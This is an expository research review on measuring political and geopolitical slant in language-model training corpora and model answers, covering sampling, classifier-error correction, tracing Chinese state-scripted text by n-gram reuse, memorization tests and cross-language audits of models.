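One article can appear in a corpus many times because other sites reprint it and the crawler returns to the same page. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora built from Common Crawl, for articles from state media, including public broadcasters such as the BBC. They found 118 million articles, or 58 million after removing duplicates across the whole collection. The larger number better reflects what a model trains on, since the model learns from every copy the developer leaves in. Pages also contain menus and advertisements. If an advertisement for beach holidays in Thailand is left in next to a report on the border clash, a classifier may rate the page as friendlier to Thailand than the report is.

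Languages are very unevenly represented. The web corpus mC4 covers 101 languages and contains 2.7 trillion tokens of English but 600,000 of Javanese, according to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). According to the same review, the English version of this corpus leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news.

The developer's processing changes the text further. *OLMo* (2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI built Dolma, an open corpus, by filtering web text for language, quality and content, removing duplicates, and mixing in other sources. *Dolma* (2024), which documents the corpus, warns that the corpus is not a representative sample of any of its sources.

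How a developer mixes sources matters because a model may train on some of them several times. Suppose a corpus holds nine million web pages and one million encyclopedia articles, and the developer uses the web pages once and the encyclopedia three times. The encyclopedia then supplies 10% of the documents in the corpus but 25% of the documents used in training. A researcher who samples the files should therefore count each encyclopedia article three times. Document length also matters, since a 5,000-word report gives the model ten times as much text as a 500-word dispatch.

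### The procedure

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured left-right political slant in English text from four pretraining datasets and two post-training ones. Their procedure is a useful model for measuring slant between countries.

They first used reservoir sampling to draw a uniform random sample, in which every document has the same chance of selection. This method works even if the corpus is too large to fit in memory and the number of documents is unknown. To sample N documents, the program keeps the first N it reads. It then adds each later document, number i, with probability N/i, and each added document replaces a randomly chosen one in the sample. With N = 2, for example, the program adds the third document with probability 2/3. Each of the first two documents survives that step with probability 1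 − (2/3 × 1/2), which is also 2/3. The chances stay equal through the end of the corpus.

For Dolma 3, the main pretraining corpus of the open model OLMo 3, they set N at 500,000 and skipped the code and mathematics parts. They then ran a language classifier and kept only the documents that scored above 0.7 for English, which left 473,837.

Two language models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, then labelled each document as left, right or neutral. Their instructions were to look for partisan terms, including "death tax" and "estate tax", the pair that Gentzkow and Shapiro had counted in Congress, and to consider the positions a document takes and what it leaves out. If one label was neutral and the other was left or right, the document got the political label. If one was left and the other right, the document got Gemma's label. Labelling 100,000 documents took about 24 hours on a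 single graphics processor, so a billion documents would take about 27 years at that rate.

Ceron and colleagues checked the classifier's labels against human ones. On 2,923 articles from popular American news sites, the classifier correctly labelled 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones (its recall). Of the articles it labelled left, 83% were left-leaning, and of those it labelled right, 80% were right-leaning (its precision). Recall was higher on documents from Dolma, at 81% for the left and 89% for the right.

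The Dolma test contained only 81 left-leaning and 64 right-leaning documents, with no neutral ones, so it cannot show how often the classifier mistakes a neutral web page for a political one. The classifier labelled about 94% of the Dolma 3 sample as neutral. If it wrongly labelled just 2% of neutral documents as political, those mistakes would make up nearly a third of all the documents it labelled political.

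The last step was to label positions on eight policy issues, so that the data could be compared with models' answers on the same issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini decided whether a document supported a policy, opposed it or did neither. For each issue, the stance index is

(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. It runs from −1 to +1. Two people had labelled 200 Dolma documents for all eight issues, with an average kappa of 0.655. They agreed best on environmental protection (0.887), but reached only 0.539 on "open foreign policy", which covers support for trade, alliances and global institutions. That is a warning for anyone who wants to label attitudes to foreign countries, because a classifier cannot match human judgment closely on questions where people often disagree.

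### What the left-right scores show

On average, 5.4% of documents in the pretraining datasets leaned left or right, compared with 2.46% in the post-training datasets. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets.

| Dataset | Use | Documents labelled | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
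| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training data contained less political text, but that text was more lopsided. Preference data needs extra care because it consists of pairs of answers, and training pushes the model away from the rejected one. A left-leaning answer that raters rejected could therefore move the model to the right.

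The 95% confidence interval for the Dolma 3 ratio, 1.73 to 1.82, accounts only for sampling error. Classifier error is probably larger. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier misses more documents on the left than on the right, which would make the true ratio higher. Dividing each count by the recall measured on Dolma documents raises the ratio from 1.77 to about 1.95, and using the recall measured on news articles raises it to about 2.25. Both figures are well outside the interval, and neither corrects for neutral documents that the classifier mislabels as political.

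To check the classifier's results, Ceron and colleagues matched web addresses in the three datasets that record them to 94 American news outlets, whose leaning they had worked out from human labels. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 79.9% and 85.9% of the matched documents. This agrees with the classifier about the direction of the lean, but the support is weaker than it looks because they counted 74 of the 94 outlets as left-leaning. A corpus that drew equally from every outlet would have taken about 79% of its documents from left-leaning ones. They also limited the check to documents that the classifier had marked as left or right.

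Scores for single issues depend on very little text. In RefinedWeb, 475 documents supported an open foreign policy and 307 opposed it, which gives an index of +0.21. Those 782 documents are 0.4% of the sample, and sampling error alone puts the index off by about ±0.07.

### Scoring by country and language

These figures measure left-right slant in English documents, not geopolitical slant, and the prompt ties "left" and "right" to the American Democrats and Republicans. An article can support alliances and free trade while attacking China. The first classifier would probably label the Thai and Cambodian state agencies' dispatches from the first morning of the clash as neutral and set them aside, though a study of the two countries would need them.

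To score a corpus by country, a researcher would first have to find the documents that mention each country. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a large set of captioned images, uses a simple method, counting captions that contain a country's name, the matching adjective or a common synonym, such as "Holland" for the Netherlands. These counts, which measure only coverage, showed that countries with many English speakers were overrepresented, while countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia had too few images for their populations.

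Measuring slant toward small countries also requires a different sampling plan. If one document in 10,000 mentions Cambodia, a uniform sample as large as the one from Dolma 3 would contain about 47 such documents, too few for a useful index. A better plan would be to search the whole corpus for the country's names and randomly sample the matches.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) used keyword searches in this way to study the opinions in five corpora on 32 US Supreme Court cases. The search on a case about lethal injection found 206 documents in Dolma. A Llama 3 model scored each document's support for the court's decision from 1 to 5. For the 80 documents that people also scored, the rank correlation between their scores and the model's was 0.68. The results barely changed when the researchers left out a fifth of the documents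 at a time, but that check can't reveal documents that the keywords missed. The choice of keywords could itself introduce slant, since a search for "Ta Muen", the Thai name of the temple, would return mostly Thai accounts of the fighting.

Each document needs a separate label (favourable, hostile or neither) for each country it discusses, because a single document can favour Thailand and be hostile to Cambodia. The classifier should also answer questions about whose account of the facts the document accepts. Li and colleagues wrote 19 yes-or-no questions of this kind for English articles about Crimea from Russian and Ukrainian state media. They used an algorithm that repeatedly picked the question most likely to reveal an article's country of origin. It chose the question of whether the article described Crimea as part of Russia for 93.9% of the articles, more often than any other question.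 Russian outlets wrote that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia had "annexed" it.

Finally, the researcher has to repeat the work in each language, with coders who read that language and a separate test of the classifier, and report an index for every pair of country and language. Pooling the languages could hide large differences. When Li and colleagues compared Russian and Ukrainian articles, they had 53 Russian articles for every Ukrainian one in English, but the ratio was less than two to one in the two countries' own languages.

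Models' answers also vary by language. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had three models rate statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to +100 (fully pro-Russian), the average rating was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. The training text in those languages might explain the differences, but Chupilkin did not trace the answers to it.

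No study appears to have published a stance index by country and language for a whole training corpus. Li and colleagues come closest, but they measured who published the text, not which countries it favours. They matched web addresses to State Media Monitor, a database that rates how closely governments control their state outlets. State media supplied only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages, but 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 7.8% in Belarusian and 6.8% in Khmer, the language of Cambodia. In Khmer, 85% of the state-media pages came from outlets under editorial control. These shares don't directly measure slant towards the country where the language is spoken, because foreign broadcasters also publish in many languages.

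The source counts also depend on which outlets block crawlers. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise from late 2024 mainly to independent public broadcasters blocking crawlers. With the monitor's 2022 ratings instead of its 2025 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82% over the same period.

### Correcting for classifier error

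In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 documents that mention Cambodia, if a classifier labelled 800 favourable and 1,200 hostile, Cambodia's stance index would be (800 − 1,200) / 2,000 = −0.20. The classifier's mistakes would carry over into any country's index.

Suppose a test on human-labelled documents shows that the classifier finds 60% of the favourable documents and 75% of the hostile ones. It also has false positives. It labels 2% of the documents that are not favourable as favourable, and 3% of those that are not hostile as hostile. If F is the true number of favourable documents, the classifier should produce 0.60F correct labels and 0.02 × (10,000 − F) wrong ones. Setting the total equal to 800 gives

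F = (800 − 200) / (0.60 − 0.02) ≈ 1,034

and the same calculation for the hostile documents gives

H = (1,200 − 300) / (0.75 − 0.03) = 1,250.

The corrected index is (1,034 − 1,250) / (1,034 + 1,250), or about −0.09. More than half of the apparent hostility came from classifier errors, mainly because the classifier missed more of the favourable documents than of the hostile ones.

However, the correction is sensitive to small changes in the estimated error rates. If the false-positive rate for hostile documents were 5% instead of 3%, H would be 1,000 and the index would be slightly positive, at +0.02. A test on 200 documents could easily miss that difference, because an estimate of 3% from that many documents has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. The error rates may also differ between the test documents and the corpus. For example, a classifier tested on American news articles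 may do much worse on forum posts.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, avoid this mismatch by taking the test documents from the collection itself. People label a random subsample, and the researcher records each document's probability of selection, π. Every document in the collection then gets a corrected label:

g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the label predicted from the classifier's output and other information about the document, Y is the human label, and R is 1 if a person labelled the document and 0 if not. The formula leaves the prediction unchanged for documents that no person labelled. For each labelled document, it adds the difference Y − g, multiplied by 1/π because that document represents others like it. The average of the corrected labels is then correct in expectation, however biased the classifier is.

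In the Cambodian example, suppose people label 500 of the 10,000 documents at random, so that π = 0.05 and each labelled document represents 20 in the corpus. The simplest form of the method uses the classifier's own labels as g. Say the classifier labelled 40 of the 500 favourable and 60 hostile, while people labelled 52 favourable and 62 hostile. The corrected totals are 800 + 12 × 20 = 1,040 favourable documents and 1,200 + 2 × 20 = 1,240 hostile ones, and the index is again about −0.09. But with error rates like those in the example, the 95% margin is about ±0.14, so the text might not be hostile on balance. Around 2,000 human labels would halve the margin.

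Egami and colleagues show that uncorrected labels can mislead. In a simulation with a classifier that was right 90% of the time, 95% confidence intervals based on its uncorrected labels contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated the share of misinformation in a set of 500 documents, using a model that labeled 78% of them correctly. The uncorrected share was off by 9 percentage points. Correcting it with 100 human labels removed the bias almost entirely, and the corrected intervals contained the true share 96% of the time. The typical error of the corrected share was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for an estimate that used only the 100 human labels, so the model's labels improved the estimate but saved little human labeling.

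A researcher can give documents that the classifier labelled political a higher chance of selection for the subsample, as long as every document has a known, nonzero chance. This helps because 500 documents chosen uniformly at random from a corpus like Dolma 3 would include only about 30 political ones. *Large Language Models* (2024), a guide for economists, similarly calls for validation data and a model of the errors. It advises researchers not to proceed if a project can't meet its conditions.

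### Classifiers with slants of their own

Classifier errors are a particular problem here because their rates may differ by country, which can create an apparent slant where none exists. Suppose that Thailand and Cambodia each have 10,000 documents with the same mix of favourable and hostile text. The classifier has the error rates given earlier for Thailand, where it labels 3% of non-hostile documents as hostile, but for Cambodia that rate is 5%. The uncorrected index would be −0.20 for Thailand and −0.26 for Cambodia.

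The kinds of models used to label documents have national leanings. Choi and colleagues tested four models, including one from the Qwen family, against UN Security Council records. One of the five tests described resolutions that had passed, so no permanent member had voted against them. It then asked the model to imagine that each had been vetoed and to name the country most likely to have done it. The models mostly chose Russia. Across all five tests, they generally portrayed China and Russia as more obstructive, and Britain, France and the United States as more supportive, than the baselines did. These results don't show how the same models would label a news article, but they are a reason to check.

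Tests that change only the name in a text give more direct evidence. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences and asked seven models, in six languages, to classify the sentiment towards the person named. In every language, every model labelled some sentences differently depending on the name. Larger models were more accurate overall but had stronger biases. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, found similar effects in smaller classifiers, where country names changed hate-speech predictions by up to 23% and predictions of negative emotions such as anger by up to 60%.

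The supposed author of a text can also change how a model rates it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements, sometimes with a false attribution. Attributing statements on international relations to "a person from China", compared with giving no attribution, lowered agreement by 24 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, 14 for xAI's Grok 2, and under 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

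DeepSeek's agreement rating for one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, so the drop partly reflects whether the view fitted the speaker, not just dislike. Labelling stance is a different task from rating agreement, but a byline from Xinhua, China's state news agency, could plausibly shift a label in a similar way.

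Combining classifiers from different countries may reduce bias, as long as they lean in different directions. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026), a study of American and Chinese models, finds that both a model's origin and the language of the prompt affect its bias. Ceron and colleagues combined an American model with a Chinese one, though they chose the pair for accuracy. If both models lean the same way on a country, as the models in the Security Council tests mostly did, combining them won't remove the error. Telling a model to be neutral may not remove it either. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that simple instructions to be neutral did little to change which country's version of historical events models preferred.

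Another remedy is to hide the names. Elbouanani and colleagues replaced real politicians with plausible invented ones, which made the labels more consistent and usually a little more accurate. Countries are harder to disguise, because a model may recognise the clash of 24 July 2025 from the drone, the barbed wire and the temple even if the countries are renamed "Northland" and "Southland". Replacing the temple's name too would remove a useful marker phrase.

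A slanted classifier can also create a false link between a corpus and a model. Suppose the same model labels the documents and serves as the judge that rates how favourable other models' answers are to each country. If it scores both the documents and the answers as more hostile to Russia than they are, the two will seem to match even if the corpus had no effect on the answers.

The best safeguard is to estimate the classifier's errors separately for each country and language, using human labels from a random subsample. The correction by Egami and colleagues then removes the classifier's national bias along with its other errors, but it assumes that the human labels are right. People also react to names, though *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), which uses statements from Austrian politics, suggests they may do so less than models. Adding a party's name changed human coders' labels only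 for parties at the ideological extremes, but changed models' labels for moderate parties too. If Thai and Cambodian coders disagree about a dispatch, no statistical correction can determine which label is right, but the researcher can compute the index with each group's labels and publish both versions.

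## Tracing state-written text in training corpora

A researcher who has a collection of government-written text can search a corpus for pages that share long sequences of words with it. This overlap, called text reuse, is a sign that one document copied the other or that both copied a third. The search requires no judgment about tone, so Thai and Cambodian coders who disagree about whether a dispatch is hostile should still have little trouble agreeing that a web page has copied three paragraphs of it. The search measures how far one state's wording has spread through the corpus.

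In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues used this approach on Chinese web text. They looked for state-coordinated media, their term for news text that a government has scripted or curated, wherever it appears.

### Two collections of Chinese state text

*The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (Waight, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) developed a way to identify scripted articles, which the government writes and newspapers reprint with light changes. The practice is clandestine, so each article's label is a prediction based on the traces that government scripting leaves. The first collection contained 530,694 articles from party and commercial newspapers, predicted to have been printed on the central government's orders between 2012 and 2022. According to SCCEI, scripted articles also made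 up about 10% of the articles on the homepage of Sina.com, a popular commercial news portal, between 2012 and 2019.

The second collection contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and carries approved content from official sources. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

Waight and colleagues searched for both collections in CulturaX, an open corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens derived from Common Crawl. Its Chinese part has about 189 million documents.

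### Scoring the overlap

To compare two documents, a program lists every sequence of five consecutive words in each. A sentence of 20 words contains 16 such sequences. The program then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, this is

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

The similarity is 1 for two documents with identical lists and 0 for two with no sequences in common. Waight and colleagues counted a pair as a match if it scored at least 0.2. For example, if a scripted article has 100 sequences, a web page has 400, and they share 40, the similarity is 40 / √(100 × 400) = 0.2, which is just enough for a match. The page reproduces 40% of the article, and the copied text makes up 10% of the page.

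The cut-off is low because web pages also contain unrelated text. Even if the same page had reproduced the whole article, it would have scored only 100 / 200 = 0.5. A complete copy would score exactly 0.2 on a page with 2,500 sequences and fall below the cut-off on any longer page. The method also ignores short quotations. A page of 400 sequences that quoted one 20-word sentence from the article would score 16 / 200 = 0.08.

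Two research assistants checked the cut-off by reading pairs of documents and judging whether they overlapped more than independently written texts would. For pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% of cases and the other in 94.8%, and both figures rose for higher scores. The assistants' agreement across all pairs, measured by kappa, was 0.66. Most of the matches are therefore real, but perhaps 5% to 14% of the weakest ones are coincidental.

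### What the matches show

More than 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched an article in one of the two collections. For pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate was between 3.28% and 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Pages about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. The political pages matter more because a model probably learns what to write about the Communist Party mainly from pages that mention it.

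A page can match a state text even if the government didn't write the page. Most matched documents share only some passages with a state text, and many are composites of several unrelated items. Chinese officials and journalists also use a large stock of fixed political phrases, so a county government's notice and a scripted article may share enough of these to match even if neither writer saw the other's text. Waight and colleagues think the spread of this standardised language across the Chinese internet probably explains more of the matches than the crawling of newspapers that carry the scripts.

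A matched page does not necessarily favour the government. A dissident's essay that quoted much of an official speech to attack it could also match, just as RT's quotations from American officials made it look pro-American. To measure slant, a researcher would still have to label the matched pages for stance. Waight and colleagues ran a separate training experiment to find out whether such text changes a model's answers.

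The match rate also depends on the archive. More pages matched when the search was repeated with 7.2 million Xinhua articles and about 90,000 transcripts from state television's evening news. Political pages again matched most often, but the rate for football and weather also rose because Xinhua covers those subjects. A larger archive of general news finds more copied text, but a smaller share of that text is propaganda.

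### Web addresses and wording

Waight and colleagues compared the matched documents' web addresses with Chinese government domains and a list of 3,383 news sites, and found that only 12.2% of the documents came from either. The list of news sites is probably incomplete, so the true share may be higher. These government and news sites supplied 7.64% of all the Chinese documents, so the matched documents were only somewhat more likely to come from them. The ten domains with the most matches included Xinhua and the central government's website, along with a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a fiction site. Together the ten supplied about 21,000 of the 3.1 million matches, less than 1%.

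A search by web address would therefore have missed most of this text. Li and colleagues searched by address and found that state media supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, about an eighth of the match rate in CulturaX. This ratio is only a rough indication because the corpora and the definitions of state media differ. Li and colleagues also note that their list contains the outlets' current addresses and may miss older pages from outlets that have moved.

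Whether documents are counted by address or by wording also affects a comparison with Wikipedia. Waight and colleagues write that documents matching state-coordinated media are about 41 times as common in Chinese CulturaX as documents from Wikipedia. For that figure, they counted state text wherever it appeared but Wikipedia text only on its own site, although other sites copy Wikipedia too. When they searched for the text of 745,640 Chinese Wikipedia articles with the same cut-off of 0.2, they found three times as many documents as they had by address, and the ratio fell to about 12.

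| What the researchers compared | State share | Wikipedia share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| State text by wording, Wikipedia by address | 1.64% | 0.0402% | 41 |
| Both by wording | 1.64% | 0.13% | about 12 |
| Both by address (government and court websites) | 1.65% | 0.0402% | 41 |

The second row is the fairest comparison for state-coordinated text because it treats both sources alike and the two sets of articles are similar in size. The last row also treats both sources alike, but it counts everything on government and court websites, including routine notices, and its similarity to the first row is a coincidence.

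### Testing models whose training data is secret

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training corpora, so outsiders have to look for traces in the models' output. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) sets out the usual reasoning. When a model continues a document from its opening words, the result should resemble the rest of the document more closely if the model trained on it.

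Models can reproduce only a small part of their training text in this way. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1% for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Sentences chosen at random from the state articles would therefore nearly always fail the test, even for a model trained on all of them. Models memorise repeated text more easily, so the researchers looked for phrases that were both common and distinctive. They used lasso regression, a statistical method that keeps only the most useful predictors, to select the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages. For comparison, they also selected 1,000 phrases that were more typical of the other pages.

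The researchers gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and had it choose the most probable continuation at every step. They then measured the edit distance between the model's continuation and the real ending, which is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. They divided this by the length of the longer text to get a score from 0 to 1, and counted a phrase as memorised if it scored below 0.4. If the longer text has 20 characters, the phrase counts as memorised when the two differ by at most seven changes, a score of 0.35.

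The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, rates at least as high as those for the comparison phrases. The rates exclude refusals, which averaged 63 state phrases and 40 comparison phrases per model. The threshold is generous, since a phrase can count as memorised even if more than a third of its characters are wrong. With a stricter limit of 0.2, the rates fell by about half.

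Some of the state phrases were slogans about Xi Jinping's thought and the need to "enhance the Four Consciousnesses". A sceptic might suspect that a model can complete a slogan simply because there is only one way to end it. Waight and colleagues tested this by finding each phrase's first half in a 5% sample of Chinese CulturaX and calculating the entropy of what followed:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of cases with a particular ending, and the sum covers all the endings found. An opening that always leads to the same ending has an entropy of 0. This was true of 44% of the comparison phrases but only 6.5% of the state phrases, so the state phrases were harder to guess.

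The result depends as much on the comparison phrases as on the slogans. Several of the published comparison phrases are legal notices that websites attach to reprinted articles, such as a statement that republication doesn't imply agreement. The median opening appeared 3,469 times in the sample for the comparison phrases and 89 times for the state phrases, so it is surprising that models completed the state phrases at least as often. Commercial corpora may contain more official text than CulturaX does, or developers may have removed many of the legal notices before training.

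### What a completed phrase proves

A model can complete a passage even if that passage was not in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model and collected passages that it could complete word for word. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. Some of these remained in the data as near-duplicates or shorter fragments, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. When Liu and colleagues also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

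This makes it hard to prove that a company trained its model on a particular scripted article. It is less of a problem when judging whether the model has learned official language, because a near-duplicate of a party slogan still contains that language.

Waight and colleagues tested longer passages to try to show that models had trained on whole articles. They took 6,499 scripted articles that had each appeared in at least 30 newspapers on a single day, and randomly chose three consecutive sentences from each article. For 37 of these passages (about 0.6%), at least one of the five models nearly reproduced the second half when given the first. Claude 3 Opus accounted for 26 of the 37. The researchers present this as evidence that the training data contains such articles, but do not try to estimate how many.

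Some of the 37 passages are weak evidence even for that. They include two telegrams of condolence from Xi, one to Russia's president after a fire on an airliner and one to Lebanon's after the explosion in Beirut, which end in almost the same words. A model that had learned the formula from one could have completed the other. A more specific passage reports an interest rate cut in May 2015, and three models supplied the correct new rates for loans and deposits. They must have learned the figures somewhere, but an independent newspaper's report of the cut would have contained them too.

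### Newer models

The five models were already old when the paper appeared in May 2026, so the project's website repeats the phrase test on ten newer ones from six companies, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Memorization Evidence* (2026), the page that describes the test, reports that newer and larger models have memorised more. Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper and built the site, writes in *state media llm* (2026) that they complete the phrases at "substantially higher rates". They still complete state phrases at least as often as phrases from general web text.

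Part of the increase may come from changes in the test. The original scoring compared the real ending only with the start of a model's answer. Recent models often add a comment before they continue the text, so the new scoring searches the whole answer for the closest passage of the same length, which can only raise the count. Messing and his colleagues rescored the old models in the same way, but the old models were limited to 64 tokens per answer. The new models were allowed 256, which gave them more chances to produce a close passage. They were also explicitly told to continue the text without commentary.

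These changes make it hard to say how much more the newer models have memorised. They should affect the comparison between state phrases and general web text much less, because each model received both kinds of phrase under the same conditions.

### What matching misses

The search can miss a copied article if a few words have changed. If an editor replaces every fifth word, 80% of the words stay the same, but every five-word sequence contains a replacement and the similarity can fall to 0. The search can also miss translations. An English version of a Chinese script would share no sequences with the original, although it might influence a model's answers in English. A classifier that labels pages by whose account of events they accept could still recognise both the edited article and the translation.

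A search also cannot find text that censorship prevented people from writing. Suppose that, without censorship, journalists would publish 100 articles about a leader, of which 20 are favourable government scripts, 10 are favourable articles the journalists wrote themselves, 40 are critical and 30 are neutral. The stance index is (30 − 40) / 70, or about −0.14. If censors block the 40 critical articles, the index rises to +1. The share of scripted articles also rises, from 20% to 33%, although the government has written nothing new. Deleting all 20 scripts would leave the index at +1, because the remaining articles would be 10 favourable and 30 neutral.

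Russian-language text has the same problem. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents a model trained on data filtered to remove Russian state propaganda, notes that Russia also systematically suppresses content that contradicts the official account. In 2023, for instance, it expanded its ban on "LGBT propaganda" so far that it effectively made public disagreement with the state's position a crime. A researcher would need outside evidence to estimate how much is missing. They could, for example, compare the corpus with a record of events like the one Baum and Zhukov compiled for Libya to see which protests or scandals the corpus leaves out.

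Finally, the method works only for governments whose texts researchers have collected. Identifying the Chinese scripts took a separate study of about 10 million newspaper articles. For Thailand or Cambodia, a researcher could search for the state news agency's dispatches, but would miss anything the government had placed in other newspapers without a label. Text planted on the web under false names is equally hard to collect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that enough of this text could survive data curation to affect about 0.13% of the documents in a corpus, roughly twice Wikipedia's share.

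The match rate of 1.64% therefore can't show whether China has more influence on training data than Russia or the United States. Comparing them would require similar archives for all three countries and a search in every language in which they publish.

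## Measuring which countries a model favours

To measure which countries a model favours, researchers have to question it, because finding state-written text in its training corpus does not show how it will answer. They mostly either ask the same question in two languages and compare the answers, or compare the model's answers with an outside reference point, such as a country's votes at the United Nations.

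The first method suits cases like the Thai-Cambodian clash, where there is no agreed record of events. A researcher could ask a chatbot in Thai and in English whether the Thai army acted lawfully. If the Thai answer favours Thailand more, the model's judgment depends on the language of the question, and the researcher can conclude this without knowing what happened at the temple. The English answer is the reference point, although it may have its own slant.

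### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English in November 2023. Nine research assistants then compared the two answers to each question and chose the one more favourable to the leader, institution or country concerned. The researchers had registered their plan in advance.

A rater who saw one answer in Chinese and the other in English would know which language each had been prompted in. Each pair therefore appeared in a single language, chosen at random, with one of the answers translated. Translated text can read awkwardly, and raters may mark it down for that. Choosing the language at random should roughly cancel this effect, because the translated answer is the Chinese-prompted one when the pair appears in English and the English-prompted one when it appears in Chinese.

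For the 70 questions about China, the assistants judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 control questions on other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

The 75.3% measures how often the Chinese-prompted answer was more favourable to China, not by how much. A model would score about 75% if its Chinese answers were much more favourable on half of the questions and identical to its answers in the other language on the rest. It could get the same score if its Chinese answers were very slightly more favourable on most questions.

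To cover more models and countries, Waight and colleagues replaced the assistants with a model judge, a language model that rates which of two answers is more favourable to a country. It compared answers to 828 questions about six countries. For China, it rated the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The results for Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. For Russia and North Korea, it rated the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time, depending on the model, as one would expect if Chinese text about those two states is friendlier than English text.

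Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models and GPT-4o judged the GPT models, so each judge was rating its own answers or those of a related model. As a check, three assistants labelled a random sample of the pairs. Using these labels to correct the results with the method of Egami and colleagues barely changed the estimates.

Because people rarely phrase questions to chatbots the way researchers do, Waight and colleagues repeated the test with real questions. They took 822 prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The researchers also estimated that about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat began with a prompt about Chinese politics. About 30% of those prompts asked for information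 or an opinion, and nearly half asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, which could pass the slant on to readers who never used the chatbot.

### Newer models and the case of DeepSeek

These models are now obsolete, but *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, reports the same test on nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, with a panel of six models as judges. All nine gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English.

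The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro had the smallest gap between languages, scoring 0.59, where 0.5 means no difference. Its score was low because its English answers were already strongly pro-China, describing the country's political system as "whole-process people's democracy". A comparison between languages cannot detect a slant that is equally strong in both.

*Cross-Model Audit*, another page on the site, deals with this by comparing different models' answers in the same language. It treats each model in each language as a competitor, which makes 18 competitors, and uses the Bradley-Terry model to give each one a strength, *s*. The probability that competitor A's answer is judged more favourable than competitor B's is

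s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Each model's answers are compared with those of two other models in both languages, and its Chinese answers are compared with its English ones. These comparisons link all 18 competitors, so they can be placed on one scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China model in both languages. Against an average competitor, the odds that its answer would be the more favourable to China were about 40 to 1, or 98%. One of the two judges was DeepSeek V3.2, an earlier model from the same company, so that judge's slant may have affected the result.

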